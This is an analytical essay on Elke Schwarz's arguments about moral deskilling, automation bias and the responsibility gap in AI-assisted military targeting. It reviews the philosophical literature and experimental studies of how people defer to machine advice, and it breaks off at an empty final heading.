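# Elke Schwarz on moral responsibility, automation bias and the responsibility gap in algorithmic warfare

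## The responsibility gap argument before Schwarz, 2004 to 2020

Elke Schwarz is a professor of political theory at Queen Mary University of London who works on the ethics of war and military technology. The Alan Turing Institute lists Schwarz as vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who press for limits on military robots. Schwarz argues that AI in targeting weakens people's capacity to take moral responsibility for killing, even when a human approves every strike.

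Philosophers had by then spent more than a decade on a different problem, the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes a wrongful harm and nobody can justly be held responsible for it. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Schwarz complained that "reams of scholarship" on the gap had not taken wider notions of moral responsibility seriously, and described responsibility as a relation in which one person answers to another. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how the older argument works and how well it has withstood criticism.

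An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but a person makes the formal decision. Military writers also distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, and a human on the loop, who supervises the weapon and can intervene.

A person is morally responsible for an act if they can fairly be praised or blamed for it, and legally responsible if a court can punish them or make them pay damages for it. The two often coincide, but a statute can make a manufacturer pay for an accident that was nobody's fault, and much blameworthy conduct breaks no law. The main body of law governing war is international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm to civilians proportionate and take precautions before attacking.

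### Matthias and the loss of control

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel and wrote more about lifts and toy dogs than about weapons. The argument starts from the premise that people are responsible for what happens only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternative actions.

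With ordinary machines the condition is easy to apply. By setting out in the manual what the device will do, the manufacturer transfers control of it to the operator. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is to blame. If the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because candles are not supposed to explode. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover drops into a hole. Society then absorbs the loss.

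Matthias then supposes that the rover can learn. It photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to pick its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can point out that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal choice depended on data the rover collected after landing. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

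Matthias observes that a programmer can inspect every line of a conventional program, but what a neural network has learned sits in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error while in use, so its designer has to allow it to make mistakes. At each step, the designer controls less of what the machine does and its surroundings shape more. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to bear responsibility for a growing class of machine actions. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he argues that morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap.

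Matthias considers the obvious remedy, which is to have a human expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, and the remedy fails because nobody would need the software if an expert were available. This objection is reasonable for a rural clinic, but it does not apply to an army that has plenty of officers and assigns one to monitor the system.

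Matthias also denies that knowing a machine's failure rate helps close the gap, because a statistic guarantees nothing about a particular case. This argument is weaker, since people are routinely held responsible for taking risks whose exact outcome they could not foresee, as when a drunk driver hits someone.

### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applied the responsibility gap argument to war. He was a founding member of the committee that Schwarz now vice-chairs, according to the introduction to *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* in Ethics & International Affairs.

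Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. There is no malfunction or confusion about orders. The system bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would bring a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI made the decision.

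1. Fighting a just war requires that there be someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it, civilian deaths above all. To kill without meeting this condition is to treat the enemy "like vermin". The relatives of the dead have a right to know who is responsible and why the killing happened, and the rules of war need people to whom they apply.
2. The programmer is not that person, unless there was negligence. If the makers disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. Besides, a machine that learns can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
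3. The commanding officer is not that person either. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for the shells that land off target, but a shell does not pick its target. The more a weapon really chooses, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and at some point blaming the officer becomes unfair.
4. Nor is it the machine. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a proper subject of punishment, and punishment requires the capacity to suffer in a way that other people find morally compelling. A machine with that capacity would be a person, and its destruction should trouble its own side as much as a soldier's death. There would then be no point in sending it to spare soldiers.
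5. So nobody justly bears responsibility for the deaths, and using the weapon is unethical.

Sparrow accepts that every war contains accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. It would also be unjust for an army to hold the officer responsible by decree, because the officer could then be punished for something no officer could control. Sparrow compares the case to that of child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

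The third step is the most important and the weakest, because it is unclear what it means for a weapon to choose. If it means only that nobody can predict exactly what the weapon will hit, Sparrow concedes that the comparison with artillery may be close enough, in which case the officer is responsible. If it means that the weapon has ends of its own, formed through its own experience, the officer has a much better excuse, but Sparrow agrees that the weapons of 2007 were nothing like that. The argument depends on machines between these two extremes, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious.

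Sparrow thinks human approval of every strike would solve the problem in the short to medium term. This solution might not last, because combat keeps getting faster, enemies can jam communications, and a force that waits for approval is at a disadvantage against one that does not.

Sparrow then raises a case that now looks more pressing than the bombed column. Engineers were working on cockpit software that would turn radar and sensor data into moving icons, each marked as friend or foe and given a threat level. The pilot would still decide whether to fire. Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot is responsible if the icon is wrong. The software is effectively a decision-support system, and the question is harder to answer if pilots are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and overlook evidence against it.

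Sparrow's argument is legalistic only in form. He is a moral philosopher, means "moral and legal responsibility" together, and rests the first premise on respect for persons, without appeal to any treaty. But his inquiry resembles a trial, in which he starts with a crime, considers the suspects one at a time, and clears each of them. He treats responsibility as something that other people assign after the act, with liability to punishment as its test.

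Schwarz is interested in taking responsibility, which means answering for an act oneself and feeling its moral weight. Sparrow touches on this when he first explains the premise. An army can meet it if somebody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill, or if others could hold somebody to account for it. But when he then rules out each candidate for responsibility, he considers only whether others could hold them to account.

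Sparrow later shifted his emphasis. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) granted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had allowed, but objected that the weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) countered that the supposed difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory.

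### Can anyone close the gap?

Ann-Katrien Oimann's survey of the literature groups authors by whether they think responsibility gaps exist, are a new moral problem, and can be closed. Oimann finds that the two sides often talk past each other. Those who worry about the gap mean only that, after a harm, no individual user of the weapon is morally responsible for it. An engineer's duty to design carefully, or a state's promise to pay compensation, does not settle whether any user is responsible.

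Johannes Himmelreich disputes Sparrow's third step, while granting for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would reliably bring it about, and if without the order it would reliably not happen. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether there is any risk of a bombing at all, but not whether the drone bombs one particular truck, since in a very similar situation it might have bombed another truck, or nothing. Similarly, a killer who has two captives and uses a machine that kills one of them at random has no control over which captive dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

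This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that commanders control nothing of moral importance, but a weaker one to Sparrow, because on this account the commander controls little more than the decision to deploy. Himmelreich accepts that the commander is not strictly responsible for the particular bombing. The commander is still answerable for it, and must explain why the risk was worth taking and perhaps apologise. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on the evidence the commander had and on whether the decision was negligent or reckless.

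The example of the killer obscures this because the killer knows that a captive will die whichever way the machine turns, whereas a commander with a well-tested drone knows only that mistakes happen. If surrendering soldiers die after a careful deployment, Himmelreich can identify someone who owes their families an explanation. That meets part of Sparrow's first premise, but it doesn't give a court anyone to put on trial.

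Oimann has a related worry about holding commanders responsible. Commanders train their soldiers, but other people largely determine how a learning weapon behaves, so it is hard to say how much a commander should have foreseen.

Seumas Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, holds that there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one. In Miller's view, politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon does if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

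Miller uses a model of joint action. For example, a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts study the drone footage, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They are all jointly morally responsible for the killing, however a court might judge each person's part.

Miller is right that someone may have done wrong even if no one can be convicted. But the "should have known" standard works best in the easy cases, where the deployment was reckless and Sparrow has no reason to excuse the people who ordered it. The hard case is a weapon that its users tested thoroughly and deployed with care. There Miller has to say, as Himmelreich does, that people are responsible for the results of a justified risk. Dividing the responsibility among more people does not make that claim easier to defend.

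Miller sees no moral gap, but still assumes that lethal weapons with no human in or on the loop are unacceptable. Miller accepts weapons that keep a human in the loop, and holds the analysts responsible for their choice of targets. Miller adds that training ought to enable the analysts to resist relying too much on the AI's selections, but offers no evidence for this claim about human psychology.

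Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard concede more to the argument. They want what they call meaningful moral responsibility, which must be justified and fair, and which the person must accept as a judgment on their own character. This is hard to establish for unpredictable weapons, because nobody intends or can foresee everything such weapons do. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore propose a "moral gambit", in which the people who design, develop and use the weapon accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, knowing the risk and hoping that nothing goes wrong. They must accept it voluntarily, so it cannot be ordered or attached to a rank.

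Oimann groups this proposal with strict liability and other practical arrangements, which settle who pays but do not address the victims' resentment. That seems a little unfair, because Taddeo and Blanchard mean to assign blame as well as payment. The real difficulty is explaining how consent makes it fair to blame someone for an outcome they could not control, if it would otherwise be unfair. An officer who accepted the gambit has perhaps lost the right to complain about being blamed, but it does not follow that the officer had any more control over what the weapon did. It is also unclear how freely a junior officer can decline.

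Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons meant not to kill. With lethal weapons, it would risk other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and on this view combatants give up their right not to be killed on the understanding that someone will kill them intentionally, not through a failed gamble. So Taddeo and Blanchard agree with Sparrow about the weapons he was writing about.

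Some of the philosophers in Oimann's survey would rather give up Sparrow's first premise. If a bridge built to an agreed standard collapses in a once-in-a-century storm and people die, nobody is to blame, and nobody concludes that building bridges is wrong. Perhaps deaths from a sufficiently reliable weapon are similar. Sparrow already allows for accidents, so the disagreement is partly about how often such deaths would occur. But a bridge is not built to kill anyone, and it is harder to tell a family that a weapon met the agreed standard when it selected their son and fired at him.

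Sparrow returned to these weapons in September 2026, in an interview with the American magazine Jacobin, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*. The *New York Times* had reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous. Its designers had built it to home in on gas tanks, and someone had picked a service station and launched the drone towards it. Weapons had long been able to do similar things. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies around until somebody switches on an air defence radar, then crashes into it. It seemed new to Sparrow that the Russians had done it, with a widely available Nvidia chip, and that civilians had died.

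Sparrow has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and expects machines to make more and more decisions about targets unless people act together to stop this. But if Sparrow's description of the drone is correct, the reasoning of *Killer Robots* implies that the drone is similar to artillery, because a person chose the kind of target, the place and the moment, and can be held responsible for the three deaths.

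## Moral deskilling and the capacity to take responsibility, 2018 to 2021

Having a person pick the target mostly solves Sparrow's problem but not Schwarz's, because she asks whether that person was in any position to make a moral decision. She worked out the argument in a book and several articles between 2018 and 2021, and the first version is more about politics than software.

*Death Machines* (2018) draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that modern politics had shrunk to the efficient management of people's survival. Schwarz applies this idea to the war on terror, whose leaders talked about rooting out a cancer and praised the surgical precision of their weapons. Drone Wars UK's *Book Review* (2018) explains that the most ethical intervention then seems to be the one that most accurately finds and removes the people who threaten the body's health. As a result, Archambault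 (2019) writes in a *Book Review* for the journal International Affairs, people stop asking whether they can justify killing and ask only how to kill better. Ethics becomes a code to follow, and it leaves out harms that are hard to count, such as lost limbs, psychological injury and the effect of overhead drones on social life.

Archambault also finds few specifics in the book, and notes that Schwarz conflates remotely piloted drones, partly automated weapons and fully autonomous ones. This is a weakness because a remote drone pilot can still choose the target, so anyone arguing that judgment has been lost has to say which judgments the machine has taken over. Schwarz is clearer about this in two 2021 articles.

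### Why a targeting system is not like a rifle

Most public debate about weapons assumes that technology is a neutral tool that serves its user's purpose, and that the user is responsible for the result. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), Schwarz accepts this view as reasonable for a soldier with a rifle, but rejects it for a system that selects what its user sees and suggests what to do about it.

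Schwarz writes in *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021) that a red badge on her messaging app makes her more likely to pick up her phone, and that over time she comes to watch for the badge. A military parallel is ATLAS, a US Army programme to help ground vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest" and a human chooses from it. The human still makes a choice, but it is hard to choose something the software left off the list, or to wait.

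Schwarz therefore thinks of a killer robot as data infrastructure with a weapon attached, which is why she discusses decision-support systems and autonomous weapons together. She sometimes goes further and credits technology with an agency of its own, but her argument requires only that the design of a screen affects what a tired officer notices. Even that claim is partly conjecture, because Schwarz concedes that there is too little research on how military interfaces influence their users, and she reasons from commercial interfaces instead.

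### Anders, Wiener and the wish to hand over the decision

Schwarz draws on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about technology after Hiroshima, to explain why people would accept this arrangement. Anders thought that modern people suffer from "Promethean shame", a feeling of inferiority to the things they make, because engineers can repair machines and build better ones, while people are born with limited abilities and then decay. Schwarz argues that people who measure themselves against machines come to find moral dilemmas inconvenient and look to technical systems for authority and absolution.

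Anders called decision-making computers "electronic conscience automatons" because people hand responsibility over to them and wash their hands of it. He also described a gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine. Schwarz writes in *Technological Totalitarianism*, a later essay for the Political Theology Network, that the greater a technology's effects, the less its users can grasp what those effects mean. She concluded in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) that people must exercise their moral imagination to keep their capacity for responsibility from atrophying.

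None of this is evidence that officers feel ashamed in front of a targeting system. Anders was writing about a whole culture, and an officer might defer to a machine out of laziness, or because it is usually right. Schwarz's argument depends on officers deferring to the machine, whether or not shame is the reason.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised a more practical worry in 1960, that machines may act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene before they finish. An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator has to know that something is going wrong before using it. Wiener compared the operator to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

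### What a person needs in order to take responsibility

Schwarz adapts an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to explain what such an operator lacks. On her version, a moral agent can take responsibility as well as have it. The agent must see herself as a moral agent among people who have values and expect things of her. She must know enough to act as one, including what outcomes she could reasonably foresee. She must also make the decision herself, free from duress and undue influence.

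Knowledge is the easiest of these to test. Schwarz describes a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An operator who sees only the network's answer cannot know that it depends on snow. An operator usually knows something about a human commander's training and prejudices, and may be able to tell when an order to strike should be challenged. A prejudice in the training data is much harder to spot. Schwarz mentions studies in which autonomous vehicle software was worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin.

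It is harder to judge whether the operator owns the decision. Schwarz thinks automation bias and time pressure push the operator towards the machine's answer. That claim depends on the experimental evidence. Her account of how the operator sees herself relies on a 2017 master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen, which found that military personnel perceive autonomous weapons as having something like a mind. An operator who thinks this may not see herself as responsible for the decision.

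Diplomats in arms-control talks want "meaningful human control", which requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to really control it. Schwarz doubts that anyone can have morally meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons, but she still thinks the phrase is useful in law as a way of keeping at least some human involvement.

### How the skill is lost

So far this is a claim about a single decision. Deskilling is a claim about what happens after hundreds of them.

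Shannon Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara University, wrote about moral deskilling before Schwarz did. Sociologists had used "deskilling" to describe craftsmen losing their skills as managers and machines took over the skilled parts of their work. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) extended the idea to moral skill in the military, and warned that the risk remains even with a human on the loop. In passages that Sigurd Hovd quotes, she argues that nobody learns courage or discipline in a classroom or a simulator, and asks what wisdom future supervisors could offer their machines if they had never practised war themselves. In *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, she adds that robots could erode moral skill even if they reduced casualties. She allows in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) that technology in general could also build moral skill.

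In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz reaches a view similar to Vallor's through Anders, without citing Vallor. She starts from the claim that ethical reasoning takes practice. David Whetham, a specialist in military ethics, calls the result "ethical muscle memory", meaning that people find it easier to do the right thing if they have already thought about a similar problem. For Schwarz, practice means facing decisions that may have no correct answer, feeling their weight, and having the courage to take responsibility for them. If software proposes the targets, an operator has fewer occasions to do this and sees less of the place where the bomb will land. The habit weakens, and ethics is reduced to checking whether the strike complies with the rules.

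Her main example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which he developed further with Patrick Ulam. The governor is software that compares a proposed attack with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then shows the operator whether it grants or denies permission to fire. If it denies permission, the operator can click for a reason, such as "Damaging cultural property prohibited". Two operators acting together can override the refusal by entering a key. Arkin and Ulam intend this to keep the operator responsible.

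Schwarz replies that the governor would not detect that the system had mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or that someone had set the limit on civilian deaths too high. The operator, with a crude screen and very little time, is unlikely to notice either error. She borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

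This is a little hard on Arkin, because human soldiers also mistake surrendering men for targets, and software that blocked some unlawful strikes would save lives. Schwarz's better point is that a lawful strike can still be wrong. Hovd retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was hiding near the Afghan border when a girl of about five or six came out with some goats to spot for the Taliban. She was legally a combatant, so a governor that checked only the law would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody on the team even raised the possibility.

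### An invented case

Suppose an officer approves strikes recommended by a decision-support system. The system recommends a strike on a man and displays a high score, a map, two photographs and a green light, which means that the expected civilian harm is within the permitted limit. The officer has 50 seconds to decide. With one click, the officer could open a log of the man's movements and see that he delivers cooking gas to every house in the street. The officer has approved dozens of recommendations that week without trouble, and doesn't open the log. The strike kills the man, who was a civilian.

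On Sparrow's argument, this death probably leaves no responsibility gap, because a person approved the strike. Sparrow's pilot with the faulty icon is a harder case, but this officer skipped a check that would have exposed the mistake. The man's relatives can hold the officer to account, and perhaps also the commander who allowed only 50 seconds.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker does so intentionally, and an honest mistake about who the target was will generally defeat the charge. A national military court might still convict the officer of negligence. If it did, an identifiable person would have been found guilty and sentenced.

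Schwarz's objection would remain even after a conviction, because nobody weighed the man's death before it happened. The officer did not know why the system had picked this man, had no time to find out, and had got used to approving its targets.

Suppose instead that the man really was a fighter. Sparrow's condition is still met, and a prosecutor has no case. But Schwarz has the same complaint, because the officer still knew very little about the man and gave the decision just as little thought. Her problem does not depend on a wrongful death, which is the best reason to treat it as separate from the responsibility gap. This also makes the problem harder to explain to an army, which will ask what the harm is if the strike hit the right person. Schwarz's answer is that killing should always remain "a troubling and morally challenging act". A more practical answer is that an officer who habitually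 approves strikes with so little thought will eventually approve one on a civilian, such as somebody who delivers gas.

### Does lost capacity excuse the officer?

The conditions that Schwarz borrows cause her some trouble here, because Fischer and Ravizza used them to explain when it is fair to hold a person responsible. If the officer lacked the knowledge and did not own the decision, then on their account the officer seems to have an excuse, and human approval has not closed the responsibility gap.

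People can be to blame for losing a capacity, as drunk drivers are for their slow reactions, but the officer did not choose the 50 seconds. A closer comparison is a surgeon whose hospital has a robot perform every operation for five years and then asks the surgeon to take over in an emergency. The hospital is mostly to blame for what follows, although a surgeon who knows they are out of practice should say so. Likewise, the officer has a partial excuse and can attribute some of the blame to the people who designed the job, but still has a duty to refuse strikes they cannot judge.

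Schwarz tends to blame people. She writes of them "abdicating" responsibility, and admires Anders for always holding humans responsible, himself included. But in the 2021 articles, those abdicating are usually "we", which would not help a board of inquiry decide whether to blame the officer, the general or the contractor.

Schwarz's complaint would stand even if everyone involved had a complete excuse. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels something that no bystander feels. Taking responsibility, as Schwarz understands it, is closer to this feeling than to admitting guilt. An officer who could no longer feel it would have lost something important, even if no one was to blame for the loss.

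### Institutions and trained judgment

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues against Vallor's idea that moral skill in war has to come from war. Hovd objects that if only combat taught people to judge combat, the US Congress would be unfit to oversee its army, and that most soldiers see too little fighting to form habits from it. Vallor's hero is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing villagers to stop the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd argues that Thompson's character was formed before Vietnam, since he had been a boy scout and an active Episcopalian and grew up in a Georgia family that denounced racism.

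This weakens the long-run part of Schwarz's argument too. Someone raised like Thompson is unlikely to forget, after a year at a screen, that killing civilians is wrong. Schwarz infers the loss of moral skill largely from the engineer Missy Cummings's remarks about skill loss in general, and does not measure it. But Hovd's objection does little to weaken her claim about the single decision. Thompson could see what was happening in the village, and he might also have approved the strike if he had been given only two photographs and 50 seconds.

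Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from a change in what an institution can do. Soldiers exercise their virtues through roles, procedures and equipment, so it need not matter if a system's design now holds knowledge that professionals once held as intuition. The danger is that the institution as a whole loses that knowledge. Hovd is surely right that software alone didn't produce the officer's predicament. With 20 minutes, a second analyst and a real right to refuse, the officer might have made a considered decision with the same program. But armies buy these systems largely for speed, so they have a standing reason not to grant the 20 minutes. Schwarz also could not accept that moral knowledge moves into a system's design without loss, since a procedure cannot feel the weight of a death.

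Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that people with good character and well-trained judgment can responsibly use systems whose workings they cannot inspect, just as an animal handler who cannot inspect a dog's reasoning learns to read its cues and knows when to rely on it. They also treat judgment as a limited resource. A commander who faces missiles, drones and sabotage all at once will start to make bad decisions, and may do better to let a machine intercept the missiles and save her judgment for the rest. By default, they would not deploy an opaque system, and they would deny one to commanders who cannot assess their own limits.

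Wood and Rebera rightly point out that exhaustion also weakens a person's moral agency, which Schwarz tends to neglect. Automating missile interception might even let operators think more carefully about strikes on people. But the proposal depends on the trained judgment that Schwarz expects to decay. A veteran who learned the job before the software arrived can supervise it well, but it is less clear how the veteran's replacement will learn. Dog handlers also find out quickly when they have misread a dog, whereas a targeting officer may never find out who was killed. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, so the officer may have to get to know a new model before understanding the old one.

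### Soldiers as parts of a machine

Schwarz concedes that the soldier has always been "an element in the wider war-machine". This is a larger concession than it looks, because if taking responsibility requires knowledge and ownership of the decision, much of modern warfare failed that test long before anyone used AI to find targets. The crew of a bomber over a German city in 1943, for example, knew almost nothing about the people below, had little time, and acted under orders. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons each put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that AI accelerates this trend without fundamentally altering the moral structure.

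Schwarz can reply that earlier machines mostly extended the soldier's reach, while targeting software takes over part of the choice of whom to kill. The difference is worrying, but it is one of degree. Staff officers chose targets for bomber crews, and the crews were no better placed to object on grounds of conscience. For the officer with 50 seconds, however, there may now be no staff officer who looked at the man's file and could explain why he was on the list.

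## Deference to machine recommendations, from the 2021 argument to the experiments of 2026

The officer with 50 seconds is hypothetical, and real officers might be more careful. Schwarz argued in 2021 that nobody should count on this, drawing on research into how people work with computers. Her paper on meaningful human control describes cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on what an operator can do. She also holds that a moral agent must see herself as one, know enough and own her decision. She does not match each limit to the conditions it undermines, but the connections are fairly easy to see.

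### Three limits on the operator

Schwarz's account of the cognitive limit draws on a 2018 briefing paper by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. People reason slowly and deliberately about weighty or unfamiliar decisions, and quickly and automatically about routine ones. When they reason automatically, they fit scraps of information into a familiar story, set doubt aside and ignore missing evidence. Schwarz argues that the faster and more autonomous a machine is, the more its operator will reason this way and the more prone they will be to automation bias.

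She adds an observation from Lucy Suchman, who studies how people interact with machines. People cannot observe each other's reasoning, so they assume that someone who acts sensibly has reasons. They assume the same of a computer, and come to treat it as the expert and themselves as its students. An operator who thinks this way still presses the button, but she has mostly stopped treating the decision as her own and may no longer see herself as accountable for it.

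The epistemic limit undermines the knowledge condition. A system can use only what somebody has turned into data, and a chair is much easier to label than friendship or enmity. An operator who doesn't know what the system's output is based on cannot tell what it leaves out. Schwarz mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, which took years to explain. Trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes.

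The temporal limit affects both knowledge and ownership, since checking a fact and making up one's mind both take time. Schwarz's examples include Phalanx, an automated defensive weapon that completes its task within a few seconds. She also argues that software forecasting a target's next action creates a sense of urgency and pushes the operator to act, though perhaps nothing else about the situation requires haste.

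Some of these limits are easier to remove than others. An army could give its officers more time, which would probably also help them reason more carefully. But an officer could study a neural network's weights for a week and still not understand its recommendations.

Schwarz concedes that training and long experience with a specific system might overcome the cognitive limit, but she doubts that operators will get the chance, because engineers keep updating the software. She also concedes that meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, partly because it can be used to answer people who think full autonomy is inevitable.

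### The evidence in 2021

Schwarz's main source on automation bias was a 2004 conference paper by Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, about software that supports urgent decisions. Schwarz took from it that the bias is especially likely when time is short, and that it can make operators lose their skills and their grasp of the situation. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* addresses the designer's side of the problem. It argues that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with little chance of failure, conditions that war does not meet, and that choosing how much to automate is partly an ethical decision.

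This was reasonable evidence that automation bias exists. But the 2004 paper was 17 years old when Schwarz cited it, and it predated the neural networks that worried her most. It also didn't show how often soldiers make the mistake, or whether they defer to a machine more than they would to a human analyst.

People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment even with evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Both errors have contributed to deaths. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, its crews followed a practice of defaulting to the automated settings, and three people died. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite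 the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as a case of aversion. On their account, the computer system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

### What people do with wrong advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, under uncertainty, and then had a robot comment on their answers. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Participants trusted a more humanlike robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one, so people seem to defer to a machine even if it isn't very humanlike.

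Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

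People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, some of the advice was right, so these rates show how much people relied on it rather than how often it misled them. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

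Another of their results is awkward for Schwarz's argument. When the adviser was well tested, people changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. They preferred the AI only when both were still in training. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to any adviser who is supposed to know better.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. Cadets abandoned a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In the rounds where the advice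 was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

These results count against any claim that soldiers inevitably defer. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while comparable members of the public made almost no distinction between the two.

It is less clear that West Point's training explains the difference, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that it does. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in deference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets were also volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public did.

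Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets were about as prone to algorithm aversion as the public, rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. These figures are hard to take at face value because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. The cadets would therefore have rejected nearly nine tenths of the correct advice they received, which is hard to believe of people who did so well in practice. The count probably includes cadets who were already right and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

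The survey was also very short for Schwarz's purposes. Cadets typically finished it in 12 minutes, so they had no time to get used to a system that is nearly always right. That may matter a good deal, because David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported in a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

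Training does not entirely remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent design, especially for systems that are likely to be upgraded. Schwarz has a similar worry about software updates.

The West Point result therefore supports her concession about training more than it refutes her argument, and it has little bearing on the epistemic limit. A cadet could see from the wing that the advice was wrong. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was hidden, and Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their test for bias because nobody could verify the answer. An officer who sees a score next to a man's name is usually in a situation like the harder rounds.

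### Whether overseers feel responsible

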